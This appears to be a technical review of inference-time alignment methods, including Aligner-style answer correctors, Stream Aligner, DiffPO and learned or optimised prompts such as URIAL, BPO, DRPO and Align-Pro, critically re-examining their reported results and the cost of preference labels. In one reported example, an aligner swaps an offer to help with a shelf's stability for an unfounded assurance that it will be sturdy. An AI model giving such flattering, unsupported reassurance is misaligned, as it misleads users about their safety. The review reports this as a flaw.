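Each training example for Aligner consists of a question x, an original answer y₀ and a corrected answer y₁. Eight open models wrote the original answers. GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and paid annotators then corrected them, which was the expensive part. The two models had instructions to make as few changes as possible, and none if the answer was already harmless. This produced about 50,000 triples.

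In one published example, a parent is angry that their daughter watched YouTube against the rules. Alpaca-7B's draft recommends taking away her tablet. The 7-billion-parameter aligner's rewrite acknowledges the parent's anger, then suggests talking with her about the rules and letting her earn the tablet back.

With μ for the aligner's probabilities, the training loss is the average over all triples of

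loss = −log μ(y₁ | y₀, x)

This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with the draft added to the input. To see why it improves the combined system, let p be the base model. The system can arrive at y₁ from any draft, so its total probability of writing y₁ is at least the probability of going through the one draft in the dataset:

P(y₁ | x) ≥ μ(y₁ | y₀, x) · p(y₀ | x)

Taking negative logarithms gives

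−log P(y₁ | x) ≤ −log μ(y₁ | y₀, x) − log p(y₀ | x)

The last term depends only on the frozen base model, so training the aligner lowers an upper bound on the loss of the whole system. Developers can do this without the base model's weights or probabilities, and one trained aligner works with any model that returns text. But the bound is loose because any particular long draft has a tiny probability, so the evidence for the method comes from experiments.

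Ji and colleagues first train the aligner to copy, using examples whose target is the draft itself, and then train it on real corrections. This warm-up improved the final results, but they found it hard to determine how much of the data to use for it.

One argument for aligners is that a small model can correct a larger one because it can concentrate on human values instead of on how to answer the question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a correction keeps 95 tokens of a draft and changes 5. If the aligner copies each kept token with probability 0.99 and gives each new token a probability of 0.2, its loss is about 9 nats. A model that writes the same 100 tokens from scratch, with an average probability of 0.4 per token, has a loss of about 92. About 8 of the aligner's 9 nats come from the five changed tokens, so training concentrates on them. But the aligner still has to know the right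 fact to correct a factual error in the draft.

### The test on eleven models

Ji and colleagues applied each aligner, without retraining, to the answers of eleven models. GPT-4 and human annotators compared each corrected answer with its original. The published percentages are

(wins − losses) / all comparisons

If the corrected answer wins 400 of 700 comparisons, ties 100 and loses 200, the score is 28.6%. A score of 0% means the corrected and original answers won equally often. The score measures how consistently judges preferred the correction, not how much better it was. The table shows some of the results for the 7-billion-parameter aligner. BeaverTails and HarmfulQA are sets of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers.

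| Test | GPT-4 | Claude 2 | Alpaca-7B | Llama2-70B-Chat | Average of all eleven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 27.7 | 90.4 | 99.4 | 95.0 | 82.5 |
| Reasoning | 6.2 | 10.4 | 78.7 | 70.1 | 55.2 |
| BeaverTails, helpfulness | 18.6 | 58.4 | 34.9 | 5.2 | 27.6 |
| BeaverTails, harmlessness | 25.8 | 30.3 | 47.0 | 2.4 | 21.2 |
| HarmfulQA, helpfulness | 16.3 | 69.4 | 38.2 | −6.6 | 16.1 |
| HarmfulQA, harmlessness | 28.0 | 42.1 | 70.7 | 4.1 | 26.4 |
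| Honesty | −1.2 | 2.0 | 11.8 | 9.1 | 4.0 |

The paper gives two different figures for this aligner's average improvement in helpfulness. The 68.9% in the abstract is the mean of the empathy and reasoning averages, 82.5% and 55.2%. The 21.9% in the results section is the mean of the two helpfulness averages on the safety tests, 27.6% and 16.1%. Neither figure reflects a typical mix of requests. The empathy prompts come from people describing strong emotions, and Ji and colleagues set aside 4,300 prompts from the same collection for training, which may explain part of that score. The "reasoning" test uses a collection of dialogues with summaries. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 general questions, the same aligner scored 5% with GPT-4, a net gain of four questions.

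In some tests, the aligners made answers worse on balance. On HarmfulQA, helpfulness fell by 6.6% for Llama2-70B-Chat, 5.7% for Llama2-7B-Chat and 1.0% for Vicuna-33B. Honesty fell slightly for GPT-4 with all three aligners, although the paper describes the 7-billion-parameter one as improving GPT-4 on all five datasets. With 700 or 817 prompts per test, the standard error can approach four points, so chance could account for any one of these losses. Still, the results show that an already cautious model has little to gain from an aligner trained largely on safety corrections.

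The large gains for closed models may partly reflect longer answers, which LLM judges tend to favor. Correction made GPT-4's answers 61% longer on average and more than tripled the length of Claude 2's, which had been very short. In a check with the smallest aligner, human ratings were close to those from GPT-4 as judge (a 14.0% gain in helpfulness for GPT-4's answers, against 12.5%), but people may share the preference for length. Still, length can't explain all the gains, since correction made Llama2-70B-Chat's answers about a quarter shorter.

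Ji and colleagues also report that Aligner beat best-of-N on eight open models. On all seven measures, its average lead was larger when best-of-N used ten samples than when it used five. If the reward model had been choosing well, more samples should have narrowed the lead. The reward model was probably a poor match for these tests, and a better one might have changed the result.

### How the aligner controls the amount of correction

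An aligner has to copy good drafts almost unchanged and rewrite bad ones. To find out how it does this, Ji and colleagues recorded the aligner's internal activations once with the original answer as its output and once with the correction. They used the differences to extract a single direction that separates correcting from copying. They then measured how strongly each layer's activations pointed in that direction during the first 20 tokens of output.

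Ji and colleagues compared one answer that the aligner rewrote heavily with one that it mostly copied. The aligner's processing of the two differed mainly in its early layers. The researchers conclude that these layers determine how much to correct, based on the quality of the draft, and that the middle and late layers make the correction.

Adding a multiple of the direction to the activations changed the amount of rewriting almost linearly (R² of about 0.93), from plain copying to much heavier revision than usual. This is good evidence that the direction controls the amount of correction. The claim about early layers has less support, because the published scans cover only two question-answer pairs. A developer with access to the aligner's weights could use the direction to adjust how much the aligner rewrites, much as β sets the strength of a reward model.

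### Correcting one sentence at a time

Aligner changes the draft only after the base model has finished, so the base model can't build on a correction. Lou, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Stream Aligner*, move the correction inside the writing process:

1. The base model writes the next sentence.
2. The aligner reads the question, the text so far and the new sentence, then copies or rewrites that sentence.
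3. The program adds the result to the text and returns the whole text to the base model.
4. The loop repeats until the answer ends or reaches a length limit.

The loss is the same as before, except that it covers only the last sentence, given the question and the preceding text. One training example asks for the remainder when the base-12 number 1531 is divided by 8. The draft converts the number to 2989, and the correction works through the powers of 12 to reach 2485. The base model would then continue from the right value. (By chance, both values leave the same remainder.)

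The mathematics results are the most convincing. Lou and colleagues used problems from the three easiest levels of the MATH competition set. An 8-billion-parameter corrector raised the accuracy of Llama3-8B-Instruct by 11.3 points, and a 2-billion-parameter one raised it by 6.1 points in nearly half the time. For Llama3-70B-Instruct, the 8-billion-parameter corrector added 3.5 points, almost as much as a 70-billion-parameter one. Stronger models, including GPT-4, wrote the training corrections, so some of their skill may have passed to the corrector. But fine-tuning Llama3-8B-Instruct directly on data from the same prompts changed its accuracy by half a point or less.

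The paper's headline figures are gains of 41.2% in helpfulness and 36.0% in harmlessness for Llama2-70B-Chat with a 2-billion-parameter corrector. Both come from round 7 of the correction loop, and the results from other rounds are quite different.

| Round | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.9 | −30.6 |
| 3 | 76.1 | 9.7 |
| 6 | 51.0 | −12.0 |
| 7 | 41.2 | 36.0 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 22.2 |

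Lou and colleagues attribute the swings to unstable evaluation, and the later decline in helpfulness to answers becoming too wordy. Nearly all the harmlessness figures equal simple fractions, such as 9/25 for 36.0% and 2/9 for 22.2%, which suggests that each round used a few dozen comparisons instead of the 700 in the test set. With 25 comparisons, the standard error can be as high as 20 points.

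The comparison with the original Aligner is also doubtful. Lou and colleagues give its gains as 21.3% and 7.2%, which are exactly the figures the 2024 paper reports for the 2-billion-parameter aligner on HarmfulQA. But their text refers to the 7-billion-parameter aligner, and they took their own test prompts from other datasets.

### Can a weak model correct a strong one?

A 7-billion-parameter aligner has far less knowledge than GPT-4, but it can still detect a cold tone, a missing warning or an unexplained refusal. It can add little to a difficult proof. Consistent with this, Ji and colleagues found that correction improved GPT-4 by 0.11% on MATH and 0.72% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. When they trained a 70-billion-parameter Alpaca model on an aligner's corrections, its harmlessness improved by 61.6% and its helpfulness by 8.2%. They suggest that harmlessness is easier to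 correct because a simple refusal is often enough.

Developers of competing methods found worse results on newer base models. In *DiffPO*, Chen, Chai and colleagues (2025) applied Aligner to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model's MT-Bench score fell from 6.78 to 4.82 out of ten and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 36.8% to 32.5%, but its harmlessness score rose from 0.93 to 0.96. Ji and colleagues had reported MT-Bench gains for all eleven of their models. One possible reason the results conflict is that MT-Bench conversations have a second turn, while Aligner is trained on single question-answer exchanges. Ji and colleagues leave longer conversations to future work.

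Chen and colleagues' own corrector, DiffPO, trains on six answers to each prompt, ranked by a reward model, and learns to turn any of the five worse answers into the best one. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for several base models, showing how DiffPO performs as the drafts improve.

| Base model | Alone | With 2B corrector | With 9B corrector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.6 | 39.4 | 50.7 |
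| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.4 | 39.9 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.0 | 43.9 | 57.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 51.6 | 43.7 | 55.1 |
| GPT-4o | 53.6 | not tested | 58.9 |

The 2-billion-parameter corrector helps the two weakest models and clearly harms Qwen2.5-14B. The larger one helps all five, including GPT-4o, which Chen and colleagues present as a weak model improving a strong one. But the quality of the final answer seems to depend mostly on the corrector, as if it were largely writing its own answer. The five models' scores span 38 points before correction, but only 5 points after correction with the small corrector and 8 with the large one.

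Another of their experiments supports this reading, because the drafts added almost nothing to the score. A Llama-3-8B model fine-tuned on the same data scored 36.35% answering by itself, and the 8-billion-parameter corrector scored 36.44% revising drafts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

An aligner's training data may matter as much as its size. *Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* (2025) trained new aligners on ordinary preference pairs, with the rejected answer as the draft and the chosen answer as the correction. A 1-billion-parameter aligner cut the helpfulness win rate of a Llama-3.1-8B model trained with DPO from 68.0% to 55.3%, and a 3-billion-parameter one cut that of a similarly trained Qwen2.5-14B from 74.5% to 60.1%. The paper attributes the drop to a mismatch between the rejected answers used in training and the drafts the aligner receives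 in use, which are usually much better. It adds that small aligners tend to repeat themselves and lose track of long texts. Another likely cause is that the chosen answer in a preference pair is not an edit of the rejected one, so the training data contains few examples of leaving a good sentence unchanged. Ji and colleagues' data, by contrast, consists of light edits.

Self-Corrector's developers chose training pairs more carefully, favoring those in which the correction was both better than the draft and close to it. According to *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness*, their corrector worked about as well on a larger model as one trained for that model.

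A developer can also reverse the order. In *Synergistic Weak-Strong Collaboration by Aligning Preferences* (2025), a small specialist model writes the draft and the strong general model refines it. This suits cases where the small model has knowledge that the large one lacks. It does not help if the problem is the strong model's behavior, because that model writes the final answer.

No published study appears to test aligners on the leading models of 2025 or 2026. GPT-4o, from 2024, is the strongest base model in the experiments above. The most recent aligner study, *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (Campbell, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), uses open models of 2 to 12 billion parameters, such as IBM's Granite 3.3. If aligners pull answers toward their own level, a small general-purpose aligner would probably worsen a current leading model's answers to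 most requests, though it might still enforce a narrow rule about tone or safety.

### Delay

With Aligner, the user sees nothing until the base model has finished its draft. If the base model writes 200 tokens at 50 per second, that takes four seconds. The aligner then writes the whole answer again, at about the same speed as any chat model of its size.

Stream Aligner can start showing text once the first sentence has been corrected. Lou and colleagues found that it took one tenth as long as Aligner to produce the first token and 80% as long per token, partly because the smaller model writes more of the text. But the base model must continue an answer that another model has edited, which not every closed service allows.

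Campbell and colleagues reduce the delay by putting the correctors inside the base model as low-rank adapters, the small added matrices that PARM also uses. The adapters act only on tokens after a special marker, so the adapted model can reuse the base model's stored computations for the prompt and draft instead of processing them again. One adapter, the router, sorts each answer into one of six types of harm or none, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections) above 80%. Answers it labels harmless go straight to the user, and each of the others goes to the adapter trained for its type of harm. This saves time and avoids needless rewriting, but it requires access to the base model's weights.

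### Added errors and fixed preferences

An aligner's training doesn't guarantee that its changes are true. In one example from Ji and colleagues, a user has built a shelf from odd parts, and Llama2-70B-Chat offers to help with any concerns about stability. The 13-billion-parameter aligner makes the answer warmer but less safe by replacing this offer with "I'm sure your shelf will be sturdy and functional", although it has no evidence for this.

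Such errors matter more in medicine. Meng, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Med-Aligner empowers LLM medical applications for complex medical scenarios*, trained a 2-billion-parameter aligner on 267,524 medical records and applied it to eight models, including GPT-4. Average helpfulness rose by between 27% and 41% on three sets of medical questions, but the median gain in honesty was only 1.7%. These scores came from reward models and cost models, which could easily miss one wrong dose in a fluent answer. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the system still needs clinical trials.

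An aligner also applies the preferences in its training corrections to every user, which affects even the length of answers. Across the eleven models Ji and colleagues tested, the longest average answer was nearly eleven times the length of the shortest before correction and about three times afterwards, because the aligner lengthened the briefest answers and shortened the longest. A user who liked Claude 2's short replies would have received longer ones.

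Properly changing an aligner's preferences requires new corrections and more training, but an instruction can shift them somewhat. When Ji and colleagues told the aligner to prioritize helpfulness in correcting GPT-4's answers, its results beat the same aligner's without the instruction by 21.7%. An instruction to prioritize empathy improved results by 17.7%, while one about harmlessness improved them by only 0.2%, perhaps because the training corrections already emphasized harmlessness.

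## Steering through learned prompts

A learned prompt changes the base model's input, whereas an aligner corrects its output. Because the prompted base model still writes the whole answer, a small helper model is less likely to reduce a strong model's answers to its own level of quality. The added input can take four forms, which differ mainly in the access they require.

| Added input | Where it comes from | Access needed to prepare it | Access needed to use it |
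|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction | Someone writes it | Text only | Text only |
| A fixed set of examples | Someone writes a few model answers | Text only | Text only |
| Learned vectors | Gradient descent through the frozen model | Weights and gradients | A running copy that accepts vectors as input |
| Text found by training or search | A program proposes prompts, and an evaluator provides the signal | Usually text only, often with many trial answers | Text only |

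The third form is prompt tuning. A language model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, before processing it. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) put extra vectors in front of the input and used labelled examples to adjust only those vectors. According to *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to fine-tuning methods that train few parameters, performance with T5-Large, a Google model, stopped improving at 20 vectors, or about 20,000 adjustable numbers. But prompt tuning matched full fine-tuning only in models with around 10 billion parameters. The vectors may not correspond to any words, so nobody can read them, and a customer who can send only text cannot use them.

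### Three examples for an untuned model

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested how much a fixed prompt can do for a model with no fine-tuning. Such a model often repeats the question or invents new ones instead of answering. When the researchers ran the untuned version of Llama-2-7B on answers from the chat version, it ranked the chat model's token first at 77.7% of positions and among the top three at 92.2%. The remaining tokens mostly concerned style and caution, such as "Thank" and "However".

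They concluded that fine-tuning mainly teaches a style. But the comparison makes the two models look more alike than they are, because the untuned model is given the chat model's text so far at every position. In a 200-token answer, the remaining 7.8% of tokens is about 16 tokens, and a single one may determine whether the model refuses.

The URIAL prompt consists of a general instruction and three hand-written questions with answers, 1,011 tokens in all. The answers open by engaging with the question, give a numbered list where appropriate and end with a friendly summary. One of the questions is a request for ways to torture a friend who stole money, and its answer explains the ethical problem and suggests something constructive. OpenAI models scored responses to 1,000 prompts from 1 to 5. With URIAL, Mistral-7B averaged 4.63, against 4.44 for its fine-tuned version, and Llama-2-70B averaged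 4.74, against 4.67. Llama-2-7B with URIAL scored lower than its chat version, at 4.33 against 4.47.

Singla, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Rewarding with Prompt Optimization Enables Tuning-free Self-Alignment of Language Models*, repeated the test with a newer version of GPT-4 as the judge and without the safety score. This time, each of the two fine-tuned models beat URIAL by 0.10 points, reversing the original results. Leaving out safety does not explain the reversal, because URIAL also led on the other five criteria in the original scores.

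Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, compared nine untuned models, prompted with URIAL, to their fine-tuned versions on MT-Bench, where each question has a follow-up. The fine-tuned version always had the higher average score. With URIAL, the untuned GPT-4 scored 7.96 out of ten on first questions but only 5.04 on follow-ups, where the released GPT-4 scored 9.03. Adding follow-up questions to the examples in the prompt raised Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44, but its fine-tuned version scored 7.73.

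URIAL's success also depended on the settings for choosing tokens. With the same settings but no examples, Mistral-7B scored 6.61 on first questions, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. Performance levelled off after 10 to 30 examples. A small search guided by a judge worked better. It chose three extra examples by their effect on MT-Bench scores and raised Llama-3.1-8B from 6.95 to 7.81 on first questions, although some of that gain probably comes from fitting the prompt to the test.

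### Black-Box Prompt Optimization

URIAL gives every user the same prompt. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Black-Box Prompt Optimization*, trained a model to rewrite each user's prompt instead. Their method, BPO, builds its training data from ordinary preference pairs:

1. ChatGPT reads a prompt with its preferred and rejected answers and compares the two answers.
2. It rewrites the prompt to ask for the qualities that made the preferred answer better.
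3. Simple rules filter out badly formed rewrites.

This produced 14,395 pairs of original and improved prompts from four public datasets. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to write the improved prompt when given the original, much as an aligner learns from pairs of answers. The rewriter typically adds hints or a request for an explanation, fills in details when a request is vague, or steers a risky request toward harmless advice. The same trained rewriter works with any model that accepts text.

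GPT-4 compared answers to the rewritten prompts with answers to the originals. On the 80 questions in Vicuna Eval, GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to the rewritten prompts won 60.0% of comparisons and lost 31.3%. The table gives wins minus losses, in percentage points, for all four test sets.

| Base model | Vicuna Eval | Self-Instruct Eval | Dolly Eval | BPO test set | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
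| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28.7 | 13.1 | 26.0 | 20.0 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 28.0 | 4.0 | 10.1 |
| Claude 2 | 20.0 | 10.3 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 8.8 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 24.1 | 5.1 | 20.0 | 18.0 | 16.8 |

The paper's abstract describes the averages as increases in win rate. If ties count as half a win, GPT-3.5 Turbo's average of 22.0 corresponds to winning 61% of comparisons. GPT-4's gain comes mostly from one test set, and its average on the other three is 4.1. Cheng and colleagues found that rewriting makes answers to open-ended questions more comprehensive, and LLM judges may prefer these answers partly because they are longer.

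Preference data mattered. Having GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite the prompts directly, without learning from preference pairs, produced an average gain of only 4.6 points. This did almost as well as BPO on Vicuna Eval but made answers worse on Self-Instruct Eval, where losses exceeded wins by 18.7 points.

BPO performed about as well as fine-tuning with DPO, though the paper presents it as better. Its average lead over DPO was 0.2 and 0.9 points on two sizes of Vicuna, an early open chat model. The evidence for combining the two methods is stronger, since rewriting prompts for the DPO-tuned models improved them by a further 12.8 and 11.2 points.

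Rewriting can also damage a request. When a user asks for a summary of a passage, the rewriter tends to change the passage as well as the instruction. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to a lack of long prompts in the training data.

### Dynamic Rewarding with Prompt Optimization

BPO learns from existing comparisons, without testing its prompts on the base model during training. Singla and colleagues' method, DRPO, searches for a prompt by trial and error, with GPT-4 Turbo judging the results and proposing changes. For each question, GPT-4 Turbo chooses two to five criteria from a list of fourteen, such as factuality, empathy and conciseness, or adds its own. It scores the answer from 1 to 5 on each criterion and averages the scores. An answer about recent news, unlike a poem, might thus lose points for not stating the limits of the model's knowledge.

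The first stage improves the answers in 16 examples, three of them from URIAL, over five rounds of scoring and revision. The second searches for a system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes every conversation:

1. The search starts from a plain instruction to be a helpful assistant.
2. The base model answers a sample question using the current system prompt and the most similar examples.
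3. GPT-4 Turbo scores the answer, explains its weaknesses and revises the system prompt accordingly.
4. The program makes three revisions of each prompt it is considering, keeps the best two and moves on to another question.
5. After 20 rounds, it returns the best prompt.

The first stage takes 176 model calls and the second takes 380. These 556 calls are needed only once, whereas best-of-16 generates 15 extra answers for every question and would reach the same total after about 37 questions. The table gives average scores on 800 questions, again with a version of GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

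| Base model | Plain prompt | DRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untuned | 2.10 | 4.06 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 3.66 | 4.06 |
| Llama-2-70B, untuned | 2.02 | 4.23 |
| Llama-2-70B, fine-tuned | 4.07 | 4.36 |
| Llama-3-8B, untuned | 1.83 | 3.88 |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 4.07 | 4.40 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.14 | 4.55 |

Singla and colleagues report that untuned models with DRPO outperform their fine-tuned versions. This is true for Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B but not for Llama-3-8B, the newest of the three.

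The results clearly reflect the judge's preferences. About 87% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's improvement came from higher scores for depth and engagement, while scores for helpfulness, clarity and factuality hardly changed. The search found a prompt that calls for storytelling, analogies and direct questions to the user. The list of criteria that guided the search included all five used in the test, so the test cannot show whether people would prefer these answers.

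The examples account for most of the benefit. Replacing the optimised system prompt with a basic one lowered Llama-2-70B's score only from 4.23 to 4.17, while removing the examples lowered it to 3.63. The search over system prompts may add so little partly because each round judges the candidates on a single question, which is a noisy way to choose among them.

### Align-Pro and the gap to fine-tuning

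How close can a rewritten prompt come to fine-tuning the base model? Trivedi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Align-Pro*, approach this mathematically. Let ρ(x′ | x) be the probability that a rewriter, which they call a prompter, turns prompt x into x′. The combined system writes answer y with probability

P(y | x) = Σ ρ(x′ | x) · p(y | x′)

with the sum running over all possible rewrites. Let R(x, x′) be the average reward of the base model's answers to x′, scored as answers to the original prompt x. The objective is the average of R minus a penalty λ · KL(ρ ‖ ρ₀), where ρ₀ is the prompter before training. The best prompter is

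ρ*(x′ | x) = ρ₀(x′ | x) · exp(R(x, x′)/λ) / Z(x)

This is the tilted distribution again, over prompts instead of answers, with λ in place of β.

The paper compares its expected reward with that of the tilted distribution T over answers, the target of fine-tuning. If no reward exceeds r_max, it shows that

reward of T − reward with prompter ≤ r_max · D₁ + r_max · D₂ − λ · KL(ρ* ‖ ρ₀)

D₁ is the distance between T and the unprompted base model. D₂ is the average distance between the base model's answers to the original prompt and its answers to prompts from the untrained prompter. Both distances are total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities.

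No prompter can reduce D₁, but the formula is only an upper bound on the gap, so the true gap can still be zero or negative. Take the three answers with rewards 0, 1 and 2 from the first section, where the expected reward was 0.5 for the base model and 1.06 for the tilted distribution at β = 1. Suppose one rewrite of the prompt leads the base model to give these answers with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, for an expected reward of 1.5. If the untrained prompter chooses equally between this rewrite and the original prompt, then at λ = 0.5 the trained prompter picks the rewrite 88% of the time and has an expected reward of 1.38. That is 0.32 higher than the tilted distribution's, although the bound allows it to be up to 0.98 lower. This can happen because the penalty on T limits changes to the answers, while the prompter's penalty limits only changes to the prompt.

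A real limit would require a lower bound on the gap, which Trivedi and colleagues leave to future work.

In their experiments, a reward model with 2 billion parameters scored the base model's answers, and reinforcement learning trained a small prompter to raise those scores. They tested two prompters with two base models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, on 100 prompts from each of three datasets. On average, GPT-4 preferred the answers produced with the prompter 58% of the time and those produced without it 29% of the time. One of the twelve comparisons was tied at 46 each, and the 46 to 37 lead in another could easily be due to chance. The average reward scores with the prompter came close to those of a fine-tuned version of the base model. GPT-4 did not judge the fine-tuned version, so the evidence on how prompting compares with fine-tuning, the paper's main question, comes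 only from a reward model.

### Twenty preference pairs and current models

The most recent work uses much stronger models to write the prompt. *Towards Spec Learning* (Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka, 2026) turns about 20 preference pairs into a system prompt. One model proposes rules that explain why people preferred the chosen answers. The method merges similar rules, checks them on other pairs and ranks them by how often they apply and how accurately they predict the preferred answer. It then combines the best rules into a paragraph describing how the assistant should behave.

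The researchers compared these prompts with DPO fine-tuning on about 1,000 pairs, using seven datasets. With GLM-5.1 as the judge, prompts based on rules from Gemma 4, a 31-billion-parameter model, won 69% of comparisons on average. Using rules from the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6 raised the average only to 71%. The prompts did well on mathematics and code but won just 53% to 58% of comparisons on general helpfulness data from HH-RLHF. In the paper's main evaluation on that dataset, the prompt scored 0.55, barely above chance, while DPO scored 0.70. Krishnan and colleagues explain that preferences about many unrelated tasks do not fit into a short list of rules. They recommend the method for people who don't have thousands of labels.

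The results also vary a lot with the judge, the prompt's format and the amount of data. When Gemma 4 replaced GLM-5.1 as the judge, the win rate on HH-RLHF fell from 58% to 29% for the same setup. On a dataset of therapy responses, a prompt with its rules written as a paragraph won 60% of comparisons with DPO, while the same rules in a numbered list won 11%. More data did not reliably help. On a dataset about common misconceptions, the win rate was 93% with 20 pairs, 27% with 30 and 75% with 40.

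Another test compared how accurately a judge model guessed which of two answers people had preferred, with and without the rules. On average over five datasets, the rules raised its accuracy from 77.3% to 80.6%. All of this gain came from a dataset of secure and insecure code, where accuracy rose from 45.0% to 66.7%. On the other four together, the rules made the judge slightly less accurate. A strong model's judgements already match many of the preferences in such data, so a learned prompt may be most useful where those judgements are poor.

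### Where the evaluator went

After preparation, none of these methods needs to score answers while the user waits.

| Method | Source of the preference signal | What runs for each request |
|---|---|---|
| URIAL | The people who wrote the examples | Base model with about 1,000 extra input tokens |
| BPO | Preference pairs, interpreted by ChatGPT | A 7-billion-parameter rewriter, then the base model |
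| DRPO | GPT-4 Turbo, inside the search | A search for similar examples, then the base model with a longer prompt |
| Align-Pro | A reward model, during training | A small rewriter, then the base model |
| Spec learning | Preference pairs, interpreted and checked by other models | Base model with a longer prompt |

This means the methods need little compute to run, and a system can store its computations for a fixed prompt and reuse them. But the prompt depends on the evaluator that shaped it. If the judge overvalues engaging answers, as DRPO's may have, the model will be prompted to make every later answer engaging. A developer who wants different behaviour needs the evaluator again. These methods also don't check individual answers for errors, whereas best-of-N scores each answer before the user sees it. People can, however, read the prompt to look for problems. Singla and colleagues checked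 theirs by hand and found no serious problems.

A developer can also combine a learned prompt with best-of-N, but this may change which prompt is best. Suppose one prompt always leads to answers worth 6, and another leads to answers worth 9 half the time and 2 otherwise. The first is better for a single answer, averaging 6 against 5.5. With best-of-4 and an accurate reward model, the second averages 8.56. *Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) shows that ignoring the selection rule when choosing a prompt can lead to substantial misalignment, and proposes a search that takes the rule into account. Align-Pro's prompter would probably combine poorly with best-of-N, since it made the base model's answers more alike.

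### What a prompt cannot do

A prompt can only bring out what the base model can already write. Lin and colleagues still recommend fine-tuning for programming, mathematics and agents. Singla and colleagues expect little improvement in weak models, which may fail to follow a complex prompt.

Prompts also have no equivalent of β for adjusting the steering smoothly. Align-Pro's λ limits how far the prompter moves from its starting point, but Trivedi and colleagues warn that a slight change in a prompt can completely change the answer. Making the prompt longer is not a reliable fix either. Pan and colleagues note that very long inputs can cause the meaning to drift.

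A model may not act on a preference even when the user has stated it clearly. In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) created conversation histories for 100 fictional users with 1,300 preferences. They asked seven models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, questions whose best answer depended on a preference. An LLM judge scored whether each answer showed awareness of the preference, complied with it and was useful.

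Scores were highest when the user had stated the preference directly. They were lower when the preference came up in the middle of another topic, and lower still when the user only hinted at it or revealed it through experiences over several conversations. Scores also fell as the history grew from 2,000 to 142,000 tokens. At the same total length, moving unrelated conversations to the end, between the preference and the question, lowered scores further.

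Some of these failures occur because the model doesn't consult the user's preference, even though it could follow it. For GPT-5 and its smaller version, adding one sentence that told the model to review the user's past preferences helped about as much as adding worked examples or retrieving relevant passages. At 247,000 tokens, however, retrieval worked best. The fictional users and the LLM judge make the exact scores uncertain, and the leading models of late 2026 may do better.

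Guo and colleagues also tested the models on unstated preferences that followed from stated ones. For instance, someone who buys cruelty-free, eco-friendly beauty products may want similar cleaning supplies. All the models did worse on these questions. With the reminder, most models scored higher on them than they had on stated preferences without it, but the two GPT-5 models still scored lower.

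## What it takes to obtain an evaluator

Reward models, aligners and learned prompts all depend on somebody's judgements about which answers are good. The number of judgements varies enormously.

| Product | Judgements used | Who or what judged |
|---|---|---|
| ARGS reward model | 112,000 preference pairs | Crowd workers |
| Aligner | About 50,000 corrected answers, on 27,000 questions | GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and paid annotators |
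| BPO's prompt rewriter | 14,395 pairs of original and improved prompts | Public preference data, interpreted by ChatGPT |
| HedgeTune's setting | About 10 million scored answers | A larger reward model |
| DRPO's prompt | 556 model calls | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Spec learning's prompt | About 20 preference pairs | Existing preference data |
| URIAL's prompt | Three worked examples | The researchers |

Even 112,000 human comparisons did not produce a very accurate evaluator. The ARGS reward model, which Khanov and colleagues trained on them, picked the preferred answer in 74.58% of held-out pairs. Some of the errors probably come from the labels. In the two projects that Korbak and colleagues cite, annotators agreed with one another on 68% and 72% of comparisons. If annotators match the majority view independently and at the same rate, then at these levels of agreement a perfect predictor of that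 view would match a single annotator's label only 80% to 83% of the time. The reward model's accuracy may therefore be closer to the highest achievable level than it appears.

### The price of a label

*Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of learning from rewards, describes human feedback as high in quality but resource-intensive and hard to extend across domains. The main resource is people's time. Suppose, as an invented example, that a crowd worker needs two minutes to compare two short answers and earns $20 an hour. Then 112,000 comparisons take about 3,700 hours and cost about $75,000, or 67 cents each.

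Expert labels take far longer. For *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten AI safety researchers to rate 135 research proposals that a language model wrote in response to 45 prompts. Four researchers rated the proposals for each prompt. For every five prompts, they worked alone for 90 minutes, then spent 60 minutes discussing their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. This took about 90 hours of expert time in total. Filtering for clear and confident preferences left 92 pairs, so each usable pair took about an hour. At $100 an hour, again an invented rate, a pair costs roughly 150 times as much as the crowd worker's comparison.

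A developer may not have to pay the price of an evaluator, because the comparisons used to train the ARGS reward model are public, and so are many reward models that other developers have trained.

### General chat in English

Many evaluators exist for ordinary requests in English. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which came from real conversations and had not appeared in earlier benchmarks. In five of the six domains, the evaluator scores one good answer and three bad ones, and succeeds if the good one scores highest, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The sixth domain, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. There, the evaluator must score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one right answer over another.

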